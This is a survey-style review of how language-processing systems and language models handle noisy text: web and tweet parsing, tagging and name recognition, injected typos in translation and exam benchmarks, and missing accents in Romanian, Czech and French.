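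Even this exception may be partly due to how the organisers made the answer key. Annotators had marked phrases, and a program converted these into links between words. The program worked well on news but made mistakes on web text, for instance in lists without "and", which the organisers left in. A constituency parser whose output goes through the same program reproduces many of these mistakes, and they are scored as correct. DCU-Paris13 combined such converted parsers, so its lead on web text may be partly spurious. In the constituency ranking, which involved no conversion, the same system came first on both web text and news.

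The blog post *Graphs for SANCL-2012 web parsing results* (2012) plots news scores against web scores and measures this advantage. Converted constituency parsers scored about 1.6 points higher on web text than dependency parsers with the same news score. According to the post, it is unclear whether they had learned grammar better or benefited from the faulty conversion. A reader cautioned in a comment that a correlation across good and bad parsers doesn't mean a developer can tune one parser on news and expect it to improve on the web. Adapting a parser to web text typically lowers its news score a little. Later work on translation found a case in which the ranking of systems reversed.

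### Why news scores overstate performance

A test set from the same newspaper as the training data is easier in several ways, one of which is that it contains fewer unfamiliar words. In Foster and colleagues' test, 2.8% of the words in the news articles did not appear in the training articles, compared with 16.6% of the words in the tweets.

The higher number of new words explains surprisingly little by itself. According to figures that Derczynski and colleagues collected, SVMTool gets 97.4% of familiar words and 89.0% of new words right on news. If the tweets had merely contained more new words, each no harder than a new word in the news, its accuracy would have been about 96%. It was actually 84.1%. Foster and colleagues report that 53.2% of the mislabelled words were new ones, which implies the following accuracies:

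| | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar words | 97% | about 91% |
| New words | 89% | about 49% |

New words are easier to label by part of speech in news than in web text because their form gives clues. An unfamiliar word with a capital letter is probably a name, and one ending in "-ing" is probably a verb form. "Ppl" and "twas" lack these clues, and SVMTool labelled "twas" a plural noun. Familiar words are also hard to label when people use them in new ways, such as "heart" as a verb.

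Names and topics also recur across the Reuters training and test stories, which are only four months apart. Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, tested three recognisers on seven collections of text, from newswire to Twitter. They found that leading systems relied heavily on the particular names in their training data, and that names absent from that data were more common in social media. The names in the news also change over time, so a recogniser that learned "Yeltsin" from 1990s news later has to recognise "Putin". Ritter and colleagues' tweets were more than a decade newer than the Reuters stories. Some of the recogniser's drop in performance therefore reflects the age of its training data, and equally recent news stories would have caused some of the same mistakes.

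Editors also make capitals and punctuation predictable, and a system trained on their work learns to depend on both. Ritter and colleagues checked 800 tweets and found that capitals were a reliable sign of a name in only about 70% of them. In the rest, people capitalised other words, often for emphasis, or wrote names in lower case. About 8% of the tweets had no capitals. The Stanford tagger labelled 13% of the proper nouns as common nouns and 20% of interjections, such as "LOL", as proper nouns.

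Finally, many language-processing systems ran several programs in sequence, each using the output of the one before. In the tweet "i heart beltran", the tagger labelled "i" a foreign word and the other two words common nouns. Without a verb, the parser treated "beltran" as the core of the sentence and the other two words as descriptions of it. After retraining on web text, the tagger labelled "i" a pronoun, and the parser analysed the sentence correctly. Tests on news hardly reveal how much the parser depends on the tagger, because the tagger makes few mistakes there.

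### Language models and many domains

Language models are already trained on a great deal of web text, so the test design changed to measure which parts of the web a model predicts well. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that measures perplexity separately on 546 domains of English text and computer code. It includes the Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank, 100 Reddit forums, tweets, and posts from the message board 4chan. Most domains have about 100,000 tokens (the pieces a tokeniser cuts text into) in each of two test portions.

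To compare training data, Magnusson and colleagues trained six models of one billion parameters each and kept everything else the same. They trained three only on filtered versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the other three on mixtures that added other sources. One of these mixtures, Dolma, includes books, academic papers and Reddit posts. All six models used the same tokeniser vocabulary, which makes their perplexities comparable. For models with other vocabularies, the benchmark uses bits per byte, a measure similar to bits per character.

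The models trained only on Common Crawl did poorly on some domains, and more training text did not consistently lower their perplexity there. Training on a huge sample of web pages therefore does not guarantee a good fit to every kind of web text. The older experiments showed a similar mismatch for models trained on news.

Such scores don't isolate the effect of noise, however. One model had a perplexity of 391,171 on academic papers from one collection and 14 on similar papers from another. Magnusson and colleagues give this as an example of how the way a text is prepared for a collection can matter more than the way it was written. The Wall Street Journal portion has a similar problem, since its words and punctuation are already separated and a special symbol replaces uncommon words. A model may predict it less well than Reddit simply because the model was trained on little text in that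 format.

Magnusson and colleagues also found that a small number of very common strings account for most of the loss, the quantity from which perplexity is calculated. A model could improve its score on forum text by predicting "the" and "and" a little better, while still failing on spellings like "rlly". They warn against assuming that a better fit to a domain means better skills in it.

Overlap between training and test data is another problem. The benchmark's filter removes any training document that shares a paragraph with the test text, but it skips paragraphs of fewer than 13 words because short matches are often coincidences. This limit is sensible for articles, but many comments and tweets fall below it, so copies of them can stay in the training data.

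For the large language models of 2025 and 2026, comparing results on edited and social media text no longer measures what it did in 2011, because their training data may include both. The old scores are also a poor guide to what these models can do. In Bawden and Sagot's 2025 comparison, GPT-4.1 translated the "moooorrreeee" post well into Czech, which suggests that a current model can handle some spellings that a news-trained tagger could not. But one post is not enough to tell how often such a model fails, or whether it does better on news.

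### What a change of corpus cannot separate

Topic, genre and spelling all change between the Wall Street Journal and Twitter, so measuring the drop in accuracy does not reveal its cause. Derczynski and colleagues examined 89 words that a tagger had mislabelled and that were missing from its training data, a small mixture of news, online chat and tweets. Slang such as "LUVZ" and "2night" accounted for 24 of them. Another 24 were ordinary, correctly spelled words, such as "Internet" and "bake", which a larger training set would probably have contained. Only 7 appeared to be typing errors, and in 6 cases the answer key was wrong. The sample is small and leaves out mistakes on familiar words, but it shows that correcting typing errors would have helped much less than one might expect from the term "noisy text".

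Genre had a clear effect in the parsing contest too. The parsers did worst on Yahoo! Answers, and Petrov and McDonald attribute this particularly to its many questions and commands, which are rare in financial news. A paired test, which uses the same posts before and after correction, would hold such differences fixed.

Some departures from standard English are hard to attribute to noise or genre alone. Foster and colleagues noticed that people on the football forum often dropped the "-ly" from adverbs, as in "played bad", and that part-of-speech taggers then mislabelled the adverb as an adjective. An editor would count this as an error, but many football fans also talk that way.

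## Experiments that add errors to clean text

To measure the effect of spelling by itself, a researcher can add spelling errors to a clean test set. A program picks a share of the words, say 10%, and changes a letter or two in each. The topic, genre and right answers stay the same, which saves the cost of labeling new text. Repeating the test with 20%, 30% and more of the words changed shows how the score varies with the amount of noise.

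Most programs that add errors to clean text imitate typing mistakes. In "really", swapping two neighbouring letters gives "raelly", hitting the wrong key gives "reslly", dropping a letter gives "relly" and doubling one gives "reallly".

The best-known early result comes from a 2018 paper on translation, Belinkov and Bisk's *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. According to Náplava and colleagues' summary, misspellings and typos significantly lowered the BLEU scores of systems that read text one character at a time, even though such systems can use the letters that "worng" shares with "wrong". Training on a mixture of clean and noisy text helped them handle some of the errors. For years afterwards, researchers generally assumed that neural translation was fragile. They based this on systems that were mostly trained from scratch on a single pair of languages,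 but the strongest systems are no longer trained that way.

### KaziText and realistic error rates

Náplava and colleagues objected that earlier experimenters had chosen the number and kinds of errors arbitrarily, and usually for one language. Their program, KaziText, takes both from corpora in which annotators corrected people's writing. It works in four steps:

1. For one group of writers, such as people learning Czech as a second language, it counts how often the annotators made each of eight kinds of correction. The result is the group's profile.
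2. It measures how much the error rate varies from sentence to sentence.
3. To damage a clean sentence, it draws an error rate for that sentence and adds errors in the proportions of the profile.
4. To make a text more or less noisy, it scales all the probabilities up or down until it reaches the intended token edit rate.

The second step makes the result more realistic than a fixed error rate would, because real writing contains some sentences with no errors and others with many.

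The researchers tested software for grammatical analysis, software for recognising names, a Czech-to-English translation system, and BERT, an early language model, on tasks such as reading comprehension. They repeated every experiment with five different random sets of errors. The tests of grammatical analysis used only four kinds of error: missing accents, wrong capitals, misspellings, and wrong prefixes or suffixes. The answer key for those tests has one entry per word, so the program that added errors could not add, remove, split or join words. The tests therefore did not measure how missing commas or scrambled word order affect grammatical analysis.

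Scores fell roughly linearly as the share of edited words rose to 30%. The decline was similar for different groups of writers, even though the groups made different mixtures of errors. Náplava and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types.

This conclusion holds for the mixtures of errors that real groups of writers produce, but some kinds of error are more harmful than others. When the researchers added one kind at a time, misspellings and wrong word endings caused most of the drop in performance on grammatical analysis, name recognition and translation. Punctuation errors consistently lowered scores for translation and reading comprehension.

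Capitals mattered most for finding names. When the researchers put whole test sets into lower case, the F1 for English names fell from 91.68 to 49.01. The Czech score fell from 83.07 to 50.69, but the German one only from 82.65 to 73.61. A capital letter usually marks a name in English and Czech, but German capitalises every noun, so capitals are a weaker clue there. The English test used the same edited Reuters stories as the 2003 contest on names, so lower-casing alone cut the score by almost half, without any misspellings, slang or unfamiliar topics.

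Lemmatisation, reducing a word to its dictionary form ("wrote" to "write"), was affected most. On text with the errors of second-language learners of Czech, the software made 20 times as many lemmatisation errors as on clean text. Part-of-speech tagging was the least affected of the grammatical tasks, but its errors still rose eightfold. A tagger only has to recognise that "wroet" is a verb, while a lemmatiser has to turn it into "write", which includes correcting the spelling.

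These ratios are large partly because the software makes few errors on clean text. A lemmatiser that gets 1% of clean words and 20% of noisy words wrong makes 20 times as many errors on noisy text, but it still gets 80% of the noisy words right.

The choice of score also affects which errors seem to matter. For translation, Náplava and colleagues used a version of BLEU that ignores capitalization, because they considered it debatable whether a translation is wrong if it copies a missing capital from the source. Casing errors lowered scores more under case-sensitive BLEU.

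### The COMET-slope

*Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, by Ben Peters and André Martins, tested the old assumption about translation on newer systems. It compared four:

- OPUS, a family of small models, most of them trained for a single pair of languages. The English-to-French one has 233 million parameters.
- NLLB, a translation model for 202 languages, in a version with 3.3 billion parameters.
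- Tower, a language model with 7 billion parameters, tuned for translation among 10 languages.
- GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the early ChatGPT.

Peters and Martins added one kind of error at a time to a standard multilingual test set, altering between 10% and 100% of the words. They scored the translations with COMET, on a scale up to 100, and gave it the clean source text so that the errors would not directly affect the scoring.

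They then reduced each curve to one number. Let d(p) be the change in the COMET score when a share p of the words contains an error. The *COMET-slope* is the number b that makes the line

d(p) = b × p

fit the measurements best. The line has to pass through zero, because undamaged text causes no loss. The slope is therefore the predicted change in the score if every word were damaged, and values closer to zero are better. The slopes for English to French were:

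| Error | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped | −71.0 | −21.8 | −18.7 | −4.5 |
| Letter dropped | −64.3 | −21.6 | −18.6 | −7.3 |
| Letter doubled | −47.4 | −3.6 | −2.9 | −1.3 |
| Neighbouring key | −73.4 | −25.1 | −27.1 | −8.2 |

If one word in five has two letters swapped, the predicted change for OPUS is 0.2 × −71.0 = −14.2 points, which takes its score from 87.7 to 73.5. For GPT-3.5, it is 0.2 × −4.5 = −0.9 points, from 88.8 to 87.9. On clean text, all four systems scored between 87.7 and 88.8, so a test on clean text alone would have shown little difference between them.

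The differences are smaller at the error rates of real text. The Reddit comments in MTNT have about 2.2 spelling errors per 100 words. If all of these errors were swapped letters, OPUS would lose about 1.5 points, NLLB and Tower about half a point each, and GPT-3.5 about a tenth of a point.

Such predictions are rough, because the heavily damaged texts largely determine the slope. The usual least-squares formula for a line through zero is

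b = Σ p × d(p) / Σ p²

The slope weights the loss per damaged word at each noise level by p², where p is the share of damaged words. A text with errors in every word therefore counts 100 times as much as one with errors in 10% of words. If the loss rises steeply at first and then flattens, the slope underestimates the loss at realistic error rates.

The table also qualifies the KaziText finding about the amount of noise. A swapped letter lowered NLLB's score about six times as much as a doubled one, so two texts with the same share of damaged words can differ greatly in difficulty. KaziText's profiles hid such differences because each mixed several kinds of error.

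Robustness in one language doesn't guarantee robustness in another. For swapped letters, GPT-3.5 had slopes between −3.8 and −6.8 for seven of the eight translation directions, but −20.9 for Korean to English. Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks. Before adding errors, the researchers split these blocks into the letters that a typist presses, so a swap imitated a real slip on a Korean keyboard.

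Peters and Martins also used another language model's perplexity to measure how natural the translations sounded. As they swapped more letters in French text, NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English, but the quality of the translations fell. A reader who doesn't know French would therefore get little warning that a misspelling had changed the meaning.

### Typos in questions to language models

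By 2026 most such experiments tested general-purpose language models, usually by damaging the questions in existing exams. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, science, logic and mathematics. One set is MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions from many subjects. In the standard setting, a program had a 50% chance of damaging each word and could change several of its letters. The scores below are averages over the six sets, without worked examples in the prompt.

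| Model | Clean | With typos | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 64.7% | 9.3 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 81.5% | 74.0% | 7.5 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 78.5% | 70.0% | 8.5 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 75.7% | 66.4% | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 66.4% | 58.9% | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 64.7% | 57.6% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.5% | 34.2% | 9.3 |

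Losses of 4 to 9 points are modest when half the words contain errors. On MMLU alone, Claude Opus 4.5 lost only about 2%. The GPT-5 result is weak evidence about how that model performs in ordinary use, because the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning. Even on clean questions, it scored below a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

Brittlebench reports a headline loss of up to about 21%, which matches the loss of the smallest Llama model when the researchers put extra quotation marks before and after the prompt. The figure comes from a formatting change that few people would make by mistake, not from typos.

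Typos also changed which model looked best. The rankings of the six Llama and Qwen models on clean and misspelled questions had an average correlation of 0.82, which rose to 0.95 when the prompt included worked examples.

An experiment that adds errors to questions is fair only if the errors don't change the correct answers. Romanou and colleagues therefore kept typos out of equations. They also had GPT-5 compare 2,400 original questions with versions that had typos, missing small words, or split or merged words. It found only five in which the errors had removed something crucial, for instance by splitting "greater than". Three human experts judged a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases.

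That check covered the multiple-choice questions. The problem is more serious in HumanEval, where a model completes a computer program and other software runs the result. Damage to words cut the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 from 47.6% to 1.8%, and that of the largest Qwen model from 37.2% to 0.9%. The lower scores are averages over typos and other damage, such as split words and stray spaces. The models had copied the damage into their code, writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number". The logic was often intact, but a program with a broken name doesn't run. This may not be a failure of understanding, since programmers usually want a model to keep names exactly as given. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same kinds of damage lowered Llama's score by only 3 points, but Qwen's by 15.

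Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, varied the amount of noise. They damaged 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question, left the answer options alone, and tested 12 open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. These are some of their MMLU scores with typing errors:

| Model | Clean | 10% of words | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.44% | 61.64% | 59.50% | 57.69% |
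| Gemma 7B | 61.75% | 60.95% | 59.42% | 58.33% |
| Phi-4 | 76.91% | 74.55% | 72.48% | 70.08% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 68.65% | 65.89% | 61.99% | 58.05% |

The first errors did slightly more harm than later ones. Llama 3.1 8B lost 1.8 points when 10% of the words had typos, but only another 4 as that share rose to 50%. Doubled letters again did less harm than other errors. With half of the words affected, the same model lost 2.6 points from doubled letters, compared with 5.3 from dropped letters and 5.8 from typos.

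Kodavali and Singh found no clear effect of noise on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and suggested that the difficulty of the questions overshadowed the typos. A simpler explanation for many of the models is that they scored close to chance on the clean questions, so typos could hardly lower their scores. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 28.6% on the clean version.

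Another of their results probably comes from a scoring error. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the small model Gemma 2 2B scored 7.4% on clean questions and 22.2% with typos in 10% of the words. Kodavali and Singh describe it as one of the most robust models. But 7.4% is lower than guessing would give, which suggests that the scoring program failed to extract many of the model's answers in the clean run. If so, the baseline is wrong and the comparison doesn't show that the model is robust.

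### Short commands

Exam questions are long enough for a model to work out a damaged word from the others, but commands to a voice assistant offer less context. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 open models on 500 commands from MASSIVE, a collection of requests to a voice assistant. The commands average about seven words. The models had to assign each command one of 60 labels, such as setting an alarm or playing music, without being shown any examples. The added typos were random letter substitutions, insertions and deletions.

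The reported losses range from 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 25.9 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest score on clean commands, 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points. As with translation, clean scores did not predict how well models handled noise.

These losses are probably smaller than they appear. With 500 commands, each answer is worth 0.2 percentage points, so 1.3, 11.7 and 25.9 can't be differences in accuracy, which would be multiples of 0.2. They do match the net loss as a percentage of the answers each model got right on clean commands. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 312 right answers, and a net loss of 4 is 1.3% of them. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, 42 of 359 is 11.7%, and for the DeepSeek model, 67 of 259 is 25.9%. If so, the three models lost 0.8, 8.4 and 13.4 percentage points.

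The models' ranking stays the same, but a net difference of four answers is too small to show that a model is especially robust. Ganesh and colleagues used a single random set of typos and acknowledge that their result for this model may not hold in general.

They also found that putting the commands into lower case changed scores by exactly 0.0 points for all 28 models that did reasonably well on clean commands. Even a harmless change normally changes a few answers, so a result of exactly zero for all 28 suggests that the commands were already in lower case. The result is therefore not evidence that capitals don't matter. Removing punctuation had almost no effect, and swapping neighbouring words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average.

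### A loss of 15 points or of 2

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, report far greater damage. In their test, typos in only 5% of the words cut the MMLU score of Llama 3.1 8B from 66.7% to 51.0%. The other studies found much smaller losses for the same model, even with far more noise:

| Study | Questions | Words with typos | Clean | With typos | Loss in points |
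|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | MMLU | 5% | 66.7% | 51.0% | 15.7 |
| Suresh and colleagues | MMLU-CF | 75% | 53.7% | 46.3% | 7.4 |
| Kodavali and Singh | MMLU | 10% | 63.4% | 61.6% | 1.8 |
| Romanou and colleagues | Six sets | About 50% | 43.5% | 34.2% | 9.3 |

A loss of 15.7 points, almost a quarter of the model's correct answers, is large for so few typos. An MMLU question that Kodavali and Singh use as an example has 23 words in its original wording. If each word has a 5% chance of a typo, the question contains about one typo on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.95²³, or 31%. If all the questions were this length, typos would have to spoil about a third of the answers that the model would otherwise get right on questions with at least one typo. In LANTERN, the same model lost only 9% of its correct answers with half of the words damaged.

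Differences in the kind of typo are unlikely to explain the gap. Suresh and colleagues made one change to each damaged word, either swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a nearby key or changing capitals. They left digits alone because a typo in a number could change the answer. Kodavali and Singh's example of a damaged question also contains nearby-key errors, "slmeone" and "becquse".

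Both studies damaged random words in the question, and the choice of words does not seem to matter either. Suresh and colleagues averaged over five sets of typos, while Kodavali and Singh report that their MMLU results typically varied by about a point or less between three sets. The version of the model also makes little difference. In LANTERN, the basic Llama model and the version trained to follow instructions each lost 1.8 points at the 10% level.

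Because the model might have seen the MMLU questions during training, Suresh and colleagues repeated the test on MMLU-CF, a version designed to exclude questions that models have already seen. A model that has memorised a question could fail to recognise it after a small change, and would then lose more points than a model that works out the answer. They describe the pattern on MMLU-CF as the same, but the loss was only 7.4 points with typos in 75% of the words. This smaller loss is only weak evidence of memorisation, because the same model lost very little when Kodavali and Singh tested it on the original MMLU, where its memory of the questions would have been just as easy to disrupt.

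A difference in the prompts is a more plausible cause. Suresh and colleagues showed Llama several clean examples before the damaged question, while Kodavali and Singh showed it none on MMLU. Brittlebench suggests that examples can greatly change the effect of typos, but not always in the same direction. With examples in the prompt, the loss from typos rose from 7.5 to 18.3 points for the largest Qwen model, but fell from 9.3 to 5.9 for Llama 3.1 8B.

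The scoring method could also cause a large drop. Some evaluation programs compare the probabilities that a model gives to the answer letters, so they always get an answer. Others let the model write freely and then search the text for its choice. Romanou and colleagues used the second method and required the model to put its letter between special tags, so a correct answer without the tags got no credit. In one of their tests with quotation marks around the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 10.7%, well below what guessing would normally give on such questions. It must often have failed to give an answer that the program could read. Typos might cause similar failures, and the score would then measure how well the model follows the format as well as how well it understands the text.

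The pattern of scores also suggests that something besides the typos, such as the layout of the prompt, may have changed between the clean run and all the damaged ones. GPT-4o mini, another model that Suresh and colleagues tested, fell from 82.1% to 74.9% with typos in 5% of the words and to 68.8% with typos in 75%. It lost more points from the first 5% of damaged words than from the next 70%. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, lost 4.8 points at the 5% level, although its written reasoning mostly suggested that it had noticed the typos. KaziText and LANTERN found no such sudden drop followed by a gentle decline. The published numbers don't prove that anything besides the typos changed.

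The MMLU-CF result, by contrast, agrees with LANTERN. If the LANTERN curve for Llama 3.1 8B continued at the same rate beyond 50%, the loss at 75% would be about 8 points, close to the 7.4 that Suresh and colleagues measured. The best estimate for this model is therefore a loss of about 2 points when one word in ten has a typo, and 6 to 8 points when most words do. The 15.7-point loss should not be treated as typical until somebody reproduces it.

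### What artificial errors leave out

Even the 10% level in these experiments is higher than the spelling error rate in most corpora where researchers have counted errors. English tweets selected for their unusual spelling had 6.9 changed words per 100, and many of those were abbreviations. Hardly anybody writes text with errors in half of the words, but tests at that level are useful for comparing models because they make small differences visible.

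Random typos are also distributed differently from real ones. People misspell some words far more often than others, and they tend to misspell them in the same way. A language model's training data probably contains "becuase" and "recieve" many times, but it may not contain "becquse" at all. Random errors may therefore make a text harder for a model than real misspellings would.

In other respects, these experiments make the task too easy. A program that swaps and drops letters will not produce "ppl", "finna" or "neva", or use "lol" to soften a statement. It also rarely turns one word into another, as writers do when they type "brake" for "break". Such errors can be harder to handle than "braek", because "brake" is a correctly spelled word. A high score on text with swapped letters is therefore weak evidence that a model understands tweets.

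Drawing errors from what people actually wrote solves part of the problem. KaziText partly does this by learning common substitutions, such as "a" for "the", from its corpora. It also uses a spelling checker to turn words into other real words. But its errors can only be as varied as the writing it learned from. Its four English corpora contain about 129,000 sentences, of which fewer than 1,000 come from native speakers and the rest from people learning English. Learners' mistakes with articles and verb endings are not typical of a native speaker typing quickly on a phone.

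Peters and Martins note that earlier studies disagree about whether training a translation system on artificial errors makes it better at handling natural ones. If the two kinds of errors were interchangeable, such training should have helped consistently.

Inserting recorded errors into clean text leaves the rest of each sentence polished. Somebody who types "u hve to let ppl decide what dey want to do" might also leave out the subject, run two thoughts together or rely on the previous message for context. A news sentence with the same misspellings has none of these features. Náplava and colleagues therefore also tested their translation system on 2,223 sentences that people had typed into a translation website, together with corrected versions.

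## Missing accents

People who write French, Czech or Romanian online often type a plain letter where the standard spelling has a marked one, as in "ecole" for "école" (school). These marks are commonly called accents, though linguists call them diacritics, and they include the cedilla in "ç" and the háček in "č". Unlike typing slips, missing accents are regular, since "é" always becomes "e", and some people leave them out of every word they type. The result is also often another correct word, which a spelling checker won't flag.

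### Why people leave accents out

*NEUROGRAF v1* (Rotaru, 2026) describes a family of language models built for Romanian, and lists keyboard layouts, messaging habits and old encodings as reasons for the missing accents. On many keyboards an accented letter takes an extra keystroke, which slows typing. An encoding is a table that gives each character a number, and ASCII, the oldest one still in wide use, has no accented letters. Readers usually understand the plain spelling from context, so people have little reason to start adding accents.

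*Use and variation of French diacritics on an Internet dating site* (Van Compernolle, 2010) compared people aged 18 to 25 with people aged 36 to 45 and found that both age and gender affected how they used accents. The paper considers three explanations: accents may be disappearing from online French, the generations may simply have different habits, or accents may be becoming a sign of prestige.

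Blattner and Williams (2022), in *The variable use of diacritics in synchronous computer-mediated French discourse*, compared French chat from 2008 and 2016, using about 60,000 words from each year. Trends in diacritic use in the channels for people in their 20s and their 50s had reversed. When they repeated an earlier study on a different part of the same 2008 chat data, one of its main findings did not hold. The rate of missing accents in one chat room in one year is therefore a poor guide to the rate in other rooms or years.

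The largest count is for Romanian. In a corpus of 92.4 billion words, Rotaru measured the share of letters that carry an accent, which is around 6% in Wikipedia and 9% in books. Rotaru treated text with a share below 0.5% as having essentially no accents, and 20.8% of the corpus fell below that threshold. The proportion of such text was 27.3% and 22.1% in the two largest collections of web pages, but 0.23% in Wikipedia. A third web collection had 0.000%, as expected from a filter that kept only lines containing all five accented Romanian letters.

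Writers are not responsible for all of these losses. In published court rulings, 4.2% of the text had no accents and 17.2% had far fewer than normal. Rotaru suspects that the software used to extract the text from PDF files dropped them. Rates for web text may also include accents lost in extraction.

### Merging and splitting

Missing accents cause two opposite problems. Two words can end up with the same spelling (*merging*), or one word can appear under two spellings because some people type the accent and others don't (*splitting*).

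| Language | Standard spellings | Without accents |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | fată (a girl), fata (the girl) | fata |
| Romanian | în (in), in (flax) | in |
| French | divisé (divided), divise (divides) | divise |
| Spanish | sí (yes), si (if) | si |
| Yorùbá | igbá (calabash), ìgbà (time), ìgbá (garden egg), igba (two hundred) | igba |

The Romanian examples come from Rotaru, the French one from *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), and the Yorùbá one from *Yo-ByT5* (Gali and Muhammad, 2026). Yorùbá, a West African language, uses accents to mark tone and dots under letters to distinguish sounds. The dissertation *Full and Partial Diacritic Restoration* compares missing accents to missing vowels in English, where "pn" could be "pan", "pin", "pun" or "pen".

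How much a missing accent matters depends on the context. *The Scrivener*, a column on legal writing, cites two American cases about Spanish. In one, two ballots were void because they had "si" without an accent, which could mean "yes" or "if". In the other, a Massachusetts court found that missing accents on cards explaining a suspect's rights had not obscured the warnings. The cards contained whole sentences, which gave more context than the single word on the ballots. Missing accents should likewise cause a language model fewer problems in a paragraph than in a search query.

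Languages also differ in how many words become identical without their accents. Ács and Halmi (2016) found in *Hunaccent* that about 41% of the words in Hungarian web text have an accent, but only 5.7% of distinct word forms are ambiguous without accents. For Yorùbá, Gali and Muhammad cite a corpus in which 85% of words carry marks and 32% of the unmarked forms have at least two valid readings.

Rotaru illustrates splitting with "mamă" (mother), which also appears in the Romanian corpus as "mama". A model has to learn that the two usually mean the same thing. But "mama" is also the correct spelling of "the mother", so the example involves merging as well. The model can't treat "ă" and "a" as interchangeable everywhere, because the difference changes the meaning in "fată" and "fata".

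To measure merging, Rotaru counted the different word forms in texts with and without accents. Longer texts contain more forms, so the count needs a correction for length. Heaps' law, a rule of thumb about vocabulary growth, provides one. If a text has N words, the expected number of different forms V is

V = K × N^α

where K and α are constants fitted to each source. Rotaru compared texts of 1,000 to 4,000 words with the number that this formula predicts. Texts without accents had 5.0% fewer forms than fully accented ones in the largest web collection, 2.4% fewer in the second largest and 3.3% fewer in the court rulings. The court rulings give the best estimate, because they share a genre and often a template. In the web collections, people who leave out accents may also write about different things.

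The 3.3% loss in the number of forms understates the ambiguity that removing accents creates. If a text uses "fată" but never "fata", removing the accent doesn't change the number of forms, but the reader can no longer tell which word the writer meant.

Texts with only some of their accents had more distinct word forms than fully accented ones. Rotaru suspects that English words and brand names are the cause. Inconsistent accents could also contribute, since a text that writes the same word as both "mamă" and "mama" gains a form.

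### What happens to the tokens

Misspelling a word usually makes a tokeniser cut it into more pieces, but removing an accent can result in fewer. UTF-8, the standard encoding on the web, stores "a" as one byte and "ă" as two. A tokeniser trained mainly on English has few pieces that contain "ă", so it tends to cut Romanian words around that letter and may split the letter into its two bytes.

Rotaru ran several tokenisers on samples of 10,000 characters of Romanian. Llama 3's tokeniser averaged 3.22 characters per piece on lightly filtered web text. On text from the filter that required all five accented letters, it averaged 2.80, or about 15% more pieces for the same number of characters. For the tokeniser of Phi-2, a small English-centred model, the increase was 27%. The two samples contained different sentences, so accents may not explain the whole increase. But Rotaru's own tokeniser,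 trained on Romanian, produced about 2% fewer pieces for the second sample, which suggests that the text was not inherently harder to tokenise.

Dropping accents can reduce the number of pieces a tokeniser produces without making the text easier for a model to understand. The model receives each piece as a number, and nothing in the numbers shows that "ă" and "a" look alike. If someone types "fata" for the Romanian word "fată" ("girl"), the model may get one common piece that it has learned to read as "the girl". With a tokeniser that covers the language well, dropping an accent can also raise the number of pieces, because "école" may be in its vocabulary and "ecole" may not. Fertility, the average number of pieces per word, is therefore a poor measure of the harm from missing accents.

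### Czech without accents

Náplava and colleagues tested the effect of missing accents in Czech with KaziText, their program for adding realistic errors. When they removed accents at the rate found in real writing, the accuracy of lemmatisation (finding each word's dictionary form) fell by about 7%. Accuracy fell much further when they removed every accent, and they describe writing without any accents as common in informal Czech on the web. Removing all accents also lowered the score for translation into English by about 10 BLEU points.

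Lemmatisation suffers because the lemma needs accents even when the input has none. Given "byt", the software has to determine whether the writer meant "byt" (a flat) or "být" (to be) and output that lemma.

The researchers had expected UDPipe, their software for grammatical analysis, to cope better because it used a version of BERT that strips accents from its input, so that "být" and "byt" become identical. UDPipe did better with BERT than without it, but its scores still fell severely on text without accents.

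Náplava and colleagues attribute this to the parts of UDPipe other than BERT. UDPipe combines BERT's output with its own representations of words and letters, which it learned from accented text. Removing the accents changes those representations but not BERT's, and many words no longer match the ones UDPipe was trained on.

Removing UDPipe's own representations would have solved only part of the problem. A model that ignores accents avoids splitting because it treats the accented and unaccented spellings of a word as one. But it also merges "být" and "byt" in every text, even when the writer typed the accents correctly.

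These systems date from 2021 and were trained mostly on well-edited text. The results show how much such systems relied on accents, but not how much a 2026 language model does.

### A French benchmark from 2026

Yu and colleagues tested newer models on French. Their benchmark has 4,200 triplets, each with an original question, a lightly edited version and a more heavily edited one that keeps all the light edits and adds more. The questions come from seven existing data sets, with 600 triplets from each:

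- guessing the star rating of a product review
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another
- reading comprehension
- choosing the most plausible continuation of a text
- mathematics
- choosing the more moral of two actions
- deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences

Each triplet involves one kind of edit: missing accents, missing apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai") or typos that replace a letter with its neighbour on a French keyboard. The heavier version changes about 10% of words for accents and typos, and 5% for apostrophes, because fewer words contain apostrophes.

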